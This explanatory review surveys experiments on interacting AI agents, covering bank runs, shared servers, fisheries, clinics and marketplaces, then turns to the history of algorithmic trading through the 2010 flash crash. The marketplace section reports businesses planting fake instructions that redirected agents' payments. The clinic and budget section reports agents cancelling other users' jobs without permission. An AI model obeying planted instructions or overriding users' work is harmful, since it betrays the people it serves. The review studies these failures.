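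Neither feature fully explains the results. Without any scheme to support the bank, the average reported probability rose towards 53 per cent, more than mild caution. Fu and colleagues also tried an easier version with four of the models, not including DeepSeek. By its published figures, the bank could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units before becoming insolvent, yet it failed in 17 of 20 episodes.

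### Promising to stay

Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises that the simulation enforced, so that a committed depositor could not withdraw. They compared three schemes:

- **Paid promises.** The bank offers a bonus to chosen depositors who agree to stay for a set time. It pays only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to commit without a bonus, and they can leave after giving one round's notice.
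- **Coalitions.** Depositors organise themselves. Members can see how much the group has committed and can vote to tell outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and nobody who leaves can rejoin.

The borrower and the founder of the crowdfunding project could use similar schemes. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in failure.

| | Bank run | Lending | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 77% | 83% | 23% |
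| Paid promises | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid agreements | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalitions | 26% | 43% | 14% |

All three schemes reduced failures in every game, but none was best in all of them. Paid promises did worst for the bank and the borrower, partly because each promised bonus is another debt. In crowdfunding, paid promises led to the fewest failures, but coalitions created more value overall because their projects launched about two rounds earlier.

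In the bank game, the bank failed in nine episodes with coalitions and ten with unpaid agreements. The gap was much wider in a harsher version with four models, where coalitions saved the bank in 15 of 20 episodes and agreements saved it in 6. The benefit of coalitions also varied greatly by model. With coalitions, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash went from losing the bank every time to saving it every time. With the two GPT-5.6 models, the bank survived only one of ten episodes.

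Fu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to confidence, since depositors who learn that others have committed are more willing to stay. But part of the improvement comes directly from preventing committed deposits from leaving. The bank fails when 8.48 of its 15 units leave, so if 6.52 units cannot leave, it survives whatever the other depositors do. Coalition members committed nearly that much, 6.35 units on average, in the first round alone. There is also some evidence for confidence, since depositors who had not committed reported about a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing when coalitions were available, compared with the 53 per cent reached without a scheme. However, the schemes also gave agents more up-to-date information, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of the promises.

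These results support the argument that enforceable promises can prevent a run, but only if depositors make them early. In the simulation, depositors can join the coalition from the first round, but real depositors would have to find each other and give up access to their money before they had any reason to worry. Fixed-term accounts already offer such a commitment, though savers usually expect a higher interest rate in return.

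### How worry spreads between banks

Rajan and Ruaño connected their depositors through a simulated social network, whereas Fu's could talk to each other only if a scheme allowed it. The simulation has three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (which failed some weeks later) and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini decides for each depositor whether to withdraw and can write a post, which that depositor's contacts read in the next round. The network is based on Twitter activity from March 2023, when a small number of accounts attracted most of the retweets. A few depositors link the banks.

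In the main run with language-model depositors, the simulated Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30 per cent of its deposits, and the simulated First Republic failed after losing 40 per cent. The regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived.

To find out how the trouble spread, Rajan and Ruaño switched the connections on and off, running each combination 20 times. First Republic failed in 5 per cent of runs when depositors were exposed only to bad news about Silicon Valley Bank, and in 5 per cent when they were connected only to others at their own bank. It failed in 20 per cent with only the links between banks, in 65 per cent when those links were combined with the networks inside each bank, and in 85 per cent with all three channels. Depositors who link two banks can spread worry from one to the other, and a well-connected network then spreads it much further.

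The paper also reports a tipping point at about 0.10 in the setting for how strongly bad news spilled over. First Republic usually survived below that value and usually failed above it. This threshold cannot hold for every network, since the bank failed in 65 per cent of runs even without such spillover when the other two channels were open.

The simulation provides better evidence about networks than about language models. The main language-model result comes from one run, and the researchers scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline. The prompt also told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many of their contacts were worried, so some of the contagion was built into the instructions. When a simple formula replaced the language model, the overall pattern was the same. The simulation still suggests that if AI savings agents read messages from each other or from the same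 few accounts, a run at one bank could spread to another that shares little with it except customers.

### Why the results differ

Language models look fairly steady in *Ex Machina* and prone to panic in Fu's bank, though the two games' payoffs differ less than these results suggest. If nobody redeems, a fund with a θ of 0.557 pays 1.114 to those who stay, the same amount that Fu's bank promises. Staying in that fund stops being worthwhile once half of the other active investors redeem, while the bank fails once 57 per cent of its deposits have been withdrawn. Fu's bank therefore resembles a fund in the middle range, where the copies of R1 disagreed. It provides no evidence about strong funds, where all the copies stayed.

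| | *Ex Machina* (language models) | Fu and colleagues | Rajan and Ruaño |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If many others leave** | The fund shrinks but can still pay those who redeem | The bank fails, and those who stayed share what is left | The bank fails, and uninsured depositors expect to lose most or all of their money |
| **What agents know** | The fund's strength, exactly or with some error | The bank's finances and last round's withdrawals | The same, plus their contacts' posts |
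| **Number of decisions** | One | Up to twelve | Up to fifty |

Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. If a third of investors redeem in a game with one decision, the fund shrinks and the game ends. In Fu's bank game, the remaining depositors see those withdrawals in the next round and must decide again when the bank is weaker, and withdrawn money cannot return. Disagreement that produces a partial run in the fund game could therefore start a full run in the bank game. Running the bank game for a single round would test this explanation.

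The information agents receive also matters. The copies of R1 agreed about each other's behaviour when each had a private reading of the fund's strength. Fu's depositors all saw the same figures, in which case theory allows both a run and no run. The experiments also used different models, and DeepSeek's results show how much the choice of model can matter, even between two similar games.

None of these experiments estimates how often real runs would occur. The figure of 77 per cent applies to a bank that researchers designed to be fragile, with no deposit insurance, no central bank and only copies of one model as customers. A forecast would require knowing how often real banks become that fragile and how many of their depositors would have agents that behave this way. Real depositors may also expect a rescue like the one in March 2023, when the US authorities stepped in within days to protect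 all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank.

Most of these studies also don't compare agents with people. Anand and colleagues compare their agents with economic theory, and Fu and colleagues compare models and schemes with each other. Only Rajan and Ruaño used data on people, which came from a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between a risky bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the risky bank became more fragile, GPT-4.1 mini moved towards the safer one, as people did, and withdrew early mainly when the danger was high. Its choices varied less than people's. This comparison covered only first-round decisions, before participants could react to each other, so it cannot show whether a group of people would have started fewer runs than a group of agents.

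## Experiments with groups of agents and mixed groups of people and machines

The depositors and investors in the main bank and fund experiments were all software. Most real systems will mix agents with people for years to come, and a few agents may change how the people around them behave. Shirado and Christakis put simple software bots into groups of people and measured how long each group took to solve a puzzle (*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, 2017).

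Each group formed a network with 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple, and the group finished once no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could change colour at any time but saw only their neighbours' colours. Their pay depended on how quickly the whole group finished, with a limit of five minutes. The experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 sessions, and in most sessions three bots replaced three people.

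Each bot reconsidered its colour every 1.5 seconds and switched if that would reduce clashes with its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The bots occupied the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones.

People alone solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots in the best-connected positions chose at random 10 per cent of the time, groups solved it in 17 of 20 sessions, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. Bots that always made the best local choice brought no clear improvement.

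A group can get stuck even when every player chooses sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange and one purple neighbour, so switching would only replace one clash with another. If Ann turns orange anyway, she clashes with her orange neighbour instead of Ben, but that neighbour may be able to end the clash by changing colour.

Bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes, but the clashes that nobody could resolve locally lasted longer. The people around these bots also experimented less. Bots that were 30 per cent random broke up such deadlocks but created more clashes overall. Bots that were 10 per cent random reduced both clashes and deadlocks, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

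Only one of the nine combinations of bot randomness and position clearly beat all-human groups. In nine independent comparisons, luck would produce at least one result this strong about one time in eight. Luck is a less likely explanation, though, because all-human groups also did best when their best-connected players occasionally made a locally wrong move. In a further experiment with 340 people, groups that knew about the bots finished about as quickly as those that did not.

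Bots can also change who deals with whom. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, people chose whether to contribute to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent. In both studies the researchers designed the bots to help the group. Agents that people buy for their own benefit, including automated cars among human drivers, may not have that aim.

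### Identical agents at two servers

Randomness can also help when identical agents compete for limited capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language-model agents sent jobs to two simulated computer servers. The larger server had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable.

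In the main test, nine agents had one last chance to get a job done. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two. If *m* agents chose the larger server and the rest chose the smaller one, the number of completed jobs was

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

The best split of requests between the larger and smaller servers completes eight jobs. All the agents saw a record showing that the larger server had just processed a request. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then sent nearly every request to that server, left the smaller one idle and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs.

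The agents tended to make the same choice because they had identical information and could not see each other's choices. Selfishness does not explain the crowding, because if the other eight agents all choose the larger server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of a place there but is certain of one at the smaller server. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not solve the problem.

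Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised completions from 6.0 to 7.25 with Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. In one test, Sol's agents never chose the smaller server if their number was below 0.7, but usually did if it was higher. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol's completions fell to 5.1 because whole groups sometimes switched together. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers until it was given an explicit rule for which server each agent should use.

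Shared information can also make agents switch back and forth together. In a version of the experiment with no breakdown, 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back to the larger one. Without the counts, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

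By contrast, the record of a successful request helped Sol's agents recover from the breakdown, though it did not specify how to divide the work. They completed 6.0 jobs on average with the record but only 2.1 without it, because most agents without it did not use the recovered server.

### Fishing, budgets and clinics

Unlike a server, whose capacity returns in the next round, a fishery can collapse permanently. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Five language-model agents decide each month how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, which is too little for all five to take 12 tons in the third month. Versions with sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared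 river use the same mathematics.

Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, but this fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. Conversation between rounds reduced overuse, although the agents, unlike the depositors in the bank experiments, could not make enforceable promises. The agents also did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

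These results are a poor guide to newer models. In a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), five of the six models with detailed results, including GPT-5, preserved the resource in every run when all agents had equal power. GPT-4o did too, so part of the improvement probably came from the rules. Agents in Borah's game earned something each round from what they left in the pool, which made restraint more attractive.

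Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested newer models on more practical tasks. They compared one agent serving all the users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

| What the users share | Measure of success | Result with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | Coordinator 64%, team 30% |
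| A queue for software changes before a release | Value of changes accepted, as a share of the best possible | Coordinator 92%, team 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Coordinator 85%, team 70% |
| A group meal order or travel booking | One user's specific request honoured | Coordinator succeeded about twice as often |

The clinic figures are for cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls. When all the details arrived in one call, the gap nearly closed for three of the five models, though not for Opus 5. The agents in these teams could exchange messages. Teams whose agents could not did far worse with the budget, and Opus 5 then reached only 7 per cent of the best possible result.

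The likely reasons differ between settings. Nobody set priorities for the overnight budget, and much of the money went on jobs that never finished. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents in teams of four took some action, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

At the clinic, agents often had the necessary facts but avoided moving another patient's appointment. Opus 5's agents tended to book the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5's suggested a waiting list or the emergency department. For four of the five models, teams that could send messages as well as share patient notes did no better than teams that had only the notes.

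In the group orders, the agent placing the order often did not see messages in time. It was sent the important request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order met the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block.

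A higher total score could also hide harm to individual users. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score counted the value of finished work regardless of whose it was.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

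The users in those experiments wanted different things, but teams whose members share a goal can fail too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team consisted of eight programmers and a project manager, which split the work into eight parts.

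The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if nobody else were treated, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

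Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on another task, therefore do not show how safely a team will act.

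Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act because the problem seems to be someone else's. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data. Teams that discovered the software was missing patients were also less likely to fix it.

Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Those behaviours may not have caused the gap, since a more cautious group may both test more and treat more patients. They also explain the gap less well for the news recommender.

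Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and reviews focused on safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work either, nor did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

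The two goals conflicted, so teams that missed more patients also spent less. Teams may have made this trade-off deliberately, but the lack of testing suggests that many did not know what they had chosen. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

### Buying and selling

Participants in a market have no project manager and may have different goals. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), simulated markets in which language-model agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or building contractor, asks questions, receives offers and pays. The study measures consumer welfare, the value of what customers get minus what they pay. A meal worth $40 that costs $18 adds $22, but a meal at the same price that lacks a required dish or feature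 is worth nothing and subtracts $18.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, the leading models still did better than a customer who bought the cheapest suitable menu without checking for features such as parking.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted.

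With every model, agents accepted the first offer most often, at rates of 60 to 100 per cent depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. If real agents did this, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their prices or quality. The fastest seller might also receive more orders than it could handle.

Some agents were easy to manipulate. Businesses could include in their descriptions fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. These are 2025 models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

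The businesses in Bansal's study could not learn from earlier sales. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) used newer models to simulate car rental markets in which six sellers could change their prices and terms. Half of the 200 customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra the seller had selected in advance. Customers usually read the terms but cancelled in time on only 36 per cent of rentals, compared with 97 per cent when an assistant could act for them.

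The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day when sellers could not respond, and $8.70 once sellers adapted. Sellers raised their daily rates but cut their fees, so customers without assistants paid only about $0.40 more on average, which was within the margin of error. Huang and Xiao had expected an increase of $3.60, based on a model that used simple rules instead of language-model agents. Prices were still moving by about $2 per period when the simulation ended, so the market had not settled.

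If agents become the main way to search, customers may also notice problems less often. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that seem good can make people less inclined to explore alternatives. That would remove one way of finding out that many agents had overlooked a better seller.

### One agent for everyone

A single coordinator would avoid many of these failures, because it receives every request and has the authority to rank them. But its errors affect everyone it serves. Opus 5's coordinator failed about 15 per cent of urgent patients in the harder clinic cases. If every clinic used it, they might all fail the same kinds of patient, and there would be no differently run clinic nearby whose results could reveal the pattern.

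Wide deployment would also concentrate power. In another version of Borah's game, one agent, the "king", chose last and could take everything the other three had left. GPT-5 had always preserved the resource when the agents were equals, but it failed in every run with a king. It succeeded in every run when the dominant agent still chose last but could take no more per round than anyone else. Even with this limit, four of the six models did worse than they had among equals.

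Unlike the king, which played for its own gain, the coordinators in *Worse Together* had no interests of their own. A real coordinator would have an owner, who could use it for their own gain. A travel platform whose agent booked for every customer could favour hotels that paid commission, and rival firms that shared an agent could use it to keep prices high.

Some narrower remedies achieved much of the same benefit. In the software queue, Opus 5's agents reached about 97 per cent of the best possible result without a leader once they knew the release manager's priorities. Clinic teams given stricter instructions booked 95 per cent of patients successfully, compared with 84 per cent for a coordinator that apparently lacked them. Teams sharing a budget also did better with a leader that could only give advice.

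These remedies still require someone to decide whose work matters most or when a patient may lose an appointment. People can inspect and dispute a published rule more easily than a coordinator's individual choices, and the rule leaves users free to choose different agents. But the rule works only if those agents follow it, and many shared systems have no owner who could enforce it.

### From small groups to whole societies

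As a group of agents grows, independent random choices waste a smaller share of capacity, while identical choices waste the same share. Suppose 9,000 agents, instead of nine, choose between servers that can take 6,000 and 2,000 jobs. If they all choose the larger server, a quarter of the usable capacity is still wasted. If each independently chooses it with a probability of 72 per cent, almost none is wasted, because random variations largely cancel out in such a large group. Among nine agents, even the best probability wastes about 7 per cent on average.

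Behaviour is harder to extrapolate to larger groups. The drop in participation between teams of four and teams of sixteen is not enough to predict what 16,000 agents would do. Even the same test can give different results on different days. In Ezaki's experiments, the share of Luna's requests that went to the larger server without the success record ranged from 27 to 52 per cent across batches run under the same conditions.

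The experiments were also short. The colour puzzle lasted five minutes, the fishing game had 12 rounds, and each clinic scenario covered one morning. Over several years, owners could replace agents that served them badly, and communities could agree on quotas and punish those who broke them. Companies could learn to exploit the agents' habits, and people could lose the skills needed to take over from the agents. Only the bot studies had human participants, so the other experiments cannot show whether people in the same positions would have done better.

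## The record of algorithmic trading

Computers have traded shares, currencies and futures alongside people for decades. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to trade, how much and at what price. Some programs split a pension fund's large order into small pieces so that it does not push the price too far. Others belong to high-frequency traders, who buy and sell thousands of times a day and rarely hold anything for long. On ordinary days, such programs have made trading cheaper and prices more accurate. In several crises, automated selling made price falls worse, or automated buyers withdrew when sellers most needed them.

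### Trading costs on ordinary days

The spread is the gap between the highest price anyone offers for a share and the lowest price at which anyone will sell it. If those prices are $49.98 and $50.02, someone who buys the share and immediately sells it loses 4 cents. The spread is a common measure of liquidity, which is how easily something can be sold without moving its price much.

Spreads on US shares narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but many other things changed in those years. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) found that the link between algorithmic trading and narrower spreads reversed once they removed changes common to the whole market, so they looked for an event that increased algorithmic trading in some shares but not others.

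The New York Stock Exchange provided a natural experiment in 2003. Until then, clerks on the trading floor typed in changes to the best prices. On 29 January the exchange began publishing these prices automatically for six shares. It added over 200 more within two months and the rest on 27 May. Programs could now receive new prices immediately, and the number of electronic messages about the most active shares rose by about 50 per cent. On any day during the rollout, researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not, while general news affected both groups.

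In the largest fifth of companies, half the quoted spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), compared with an average of 5.31 from 2001 to 2005. The half-spread traders actually paid narrowed by 0.17 basis points, saving 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. Traders also offered fewer shares at the best price, but Hendershott and colleagues calculate that even large investors gained overall.

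Spreads narrowed mainly because sellers lost less money on out-of-date prices. Suppose good news raises the value of the share to $50.10. A person who has offered to sell at $50.02 may need several seconds to react, and a faster trader can buy first, gaining 8 cents at the seller's expense. Sellers widen their spreads to cover such losses, and programs that update prices quickly incur fewer of them. Quoted prices also became more informative, according to the abstract of the published paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

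Part of the benefit went to the traders who supplied liquidity rather than to investors. These traders earned more per trade after the change, perhaps because few firms yet had good programs and competition between them was weak. Smaller companies' shares showed no clear effect, but most of them switched on the last date, which left few unswitched shares for comparison.

This is strong evidence about cause and effect because the exchange, not the traders, set the dates. The order was not random, since the exchange began with large, active shares and with floor traders who were open to new technology, but the comparison follows each share over time. The comparison covers eight months in which the market mostly rose and people still handled most trades on the floor, so it shows what programs added to a working human market in good conditions.

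### Currency prices and correlated strategies

Hendershott and colleagues had to estimate algorithmic trading from message traffic. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) uses records from a major currency platform that showed whether a person or a computer had placed each order. It covers trading between the euro, dollar and yen from 2003 to 2007. Over that period, the share of trading with a computer on at least one side rose from almost nothing to about 60 per cent for euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80 per cent for euro-yen.

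Three exchange rates can be inconsistent with one another. If a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 130 yen. If it sells for 130.13, a trader can turn $1.30 into a euro, the euro into 130.13 yen and the yen into $1.3013. Chances to make at least a hundredth of a per cent in this way existed about 0.5 per cent of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03 per cent of the time by 2007.

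More computer trading in one minute predicted fewer such chances in the next. A second method, which tries to separate effects that occur within the same minute, produced the same result, though it assumes that the underlying relationship stayed constant for four years. Price changes also became harder to predict from the changes just before them, as expected if prices already reflect what traders know. For euro-yen, the average size of the correlation between successive five-second changes fell from 0.3 to 0.03.

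The study also tested whether computers used similar strategies. The researchers could not see the strategies, but two programs that both want to buy at the same moment cannot trade with each other. Computers with similar strategies should therefore trade with each other less often than chance would predict. The test compares four kinds of trade:

R = (HC / CC) ÷ (HH / CH)

The first letter shows who offered the price and the second who accepted it, with H for a human and C for a computer. Suppose computers place 30 per cent of the orders on each side. If orders are matched at random, CC is 9 per cent of trades, HC and CH are 21 per cent each, and HH is 49 per cent, so R is 1. If CC is only 5 per cent of trades, HC and CH rise to 25 per cent each, HH falls to 45 per cent, and R rises to 2.8.

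In all three currency pairs, R was above 1 on more than 95 per cent of days. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge that people using similar strategies could produce the same pattern. They think computers using similar strategies are the more likely explanation, because traders told them that only a few automated strategies were in use in the early years.

Yet the more correlated the computers seemed, the fewer contradictions remained between the exchange rates. Acting alike did no harm here because the computers were all trading in the correct direction. That direction can be calculated from the exchange rates, and the opportunity vanishes once somebody takes it, so there is little danger of pushing the price far past its correct level. The value of a company is much less certain, and many programs could misjudge it together. The 2014 version of *Rise of the Machines* similarly concludes only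 that correlated strategies did not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average", and a few terrible hours would barely affect an average over four years.

### Selling rules in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many investors blamed portfolio insurance, which uses rules for limiting a fund's losses by selling shares as their price falls.

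In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million must never fall below $80 million. The rule is to hold shares worth three times the difference between the fund's value and that minimum, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses $6 million and the difference shrinks from $20 million to $14 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund must sell $12 million of the $54 million it still holds.

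One fund can follow this rule safely if others are willing to buy. When many funds follow it at once, their sales lower prices and trigger more sales. The effect multiplies, as it does with agents that react to each other's losses. If each fall of 1 per cent leads to sales that push prices down by a further 0.9 per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 10 per cent. The rule ignores what the shares are worth, so funds keep selling even when the shares have become cheap.

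Portfolio insurers often sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was cheaper than selling shares. According to the "cascade" theory of the crash, their sales made futures cheaper than the shares. Other traders then bought futures and sold shares to profit from the difference, which lowered share prices and triggered the insurers' selling rules again.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988) doubted the cascade theory of the 1987 crash after surveying large brokers about their trades. It thought the theory's assumptions might not match how firms actually traded, and that the cascade was at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices that resulted from the general fall and did not cause it. The CFTC regulated the futures market, which would be at fault if the theory were right. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady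 disagreed in the same month and gave portfolio insurers' mechanical selling a large role in the crash.

Share prices also fell steeply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare, so it cannot explain the whole crash. It probably deepened the US fall on 19 October 1987, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no way to observe how far prices would have fallen without it.

### Similar funds in August 2007

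In early August 2007, a group of hedge funds lost money because they held similar positions. Each had built its own models, whereas portfolio insurers had shared a type of rule. The funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market was supposed to have little effect on them.

Khandani and Lo, whose work Chaboud and colleagues cite, studied the large losses that many of these strategies made at that time. They attribute the losses to one or more big funds closing their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings.

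Borrowing spreads this kind of loss from one fund to another. Suppose a fund with $10 million of its own money owns $40 million of shares and has sold another $40 million short. If the shares it owns fall by 2 per cent and those it has sold short rise by 2 per cent, the fund loses $1.6 million, or 16 per cent of its money. Its positions are still worth $80 million. To restore the original eight-to-one ratio of positions to its own money, it must cut them to about $67 million. It does so by selling the shares that have just fallen and buying back those that have just risen, which deepens the losses of funds with similar positions.

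A fund may know that prices are wrong and still sell because its lenders or its own risk limits require it to, so a better estimate of value would not prevent the sale. This is also a gap in Friedman's argument that profitable speculators stabilise prices, since a speculator who is right may still run out of money before the price recovers.

The broad US market ended that week higher, so share indices showed little of what was happening to these funds. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they inferred who sold and why by simulating typical strategies with market prices. Chaboud and colleagues note that the danger applies to traders with similar strategies whether or not they use algorithms.

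### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The losses of August 2007 developed over days, but in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate futures and share trading respectively. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

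The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the total value of orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. |
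| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
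| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares collapse, some to one cent. |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes while prices are rising. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices. |

The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It took 20 minutes to complete the sale, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price.

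High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. In the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading by rapidly passing contracts back and forth, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. Such trades made the selling program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume sells 4,500 contracts a minute instead of 900, even if the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands.

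#### How much the large seller mattered

The official report does not name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company argued that its 75,000 contracts were just 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such orders easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. But the order was concentrated in 20 minutes when buyers were scarce, and it was designed to make up a much larger share of trading during that time.

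The official figures give the company a better defence. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while all the investors who were reducing their holdings had sold over 80,000. It then sold the other 40,000 as prices recovered. The market could therefore absorb an order of that size without crashing once buyers had returned.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) summarises several different accounts from other researchers. The data company Nanex argues that the large seller never sent orders that demanded an immediate trade. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades, find that half of its orders were market orders, which do demand one. They emphasise that the link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. Traders normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the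 other. If they stopped doing so, buyers in one market could not reach sellers in the other. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that day that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, but how much it contributed to the crash remains disputed.

#### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, for the day of the crash and the three days before. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders, which took part in about 34 per cent of trading on the three earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

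These traders did not change their behaviour when prices collapsed. Their buying and selling had the same relationship to price movements as on the earlier days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, during the crash or before it. Slower market makers held at most 1,500. But in the 13 minutes up to 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

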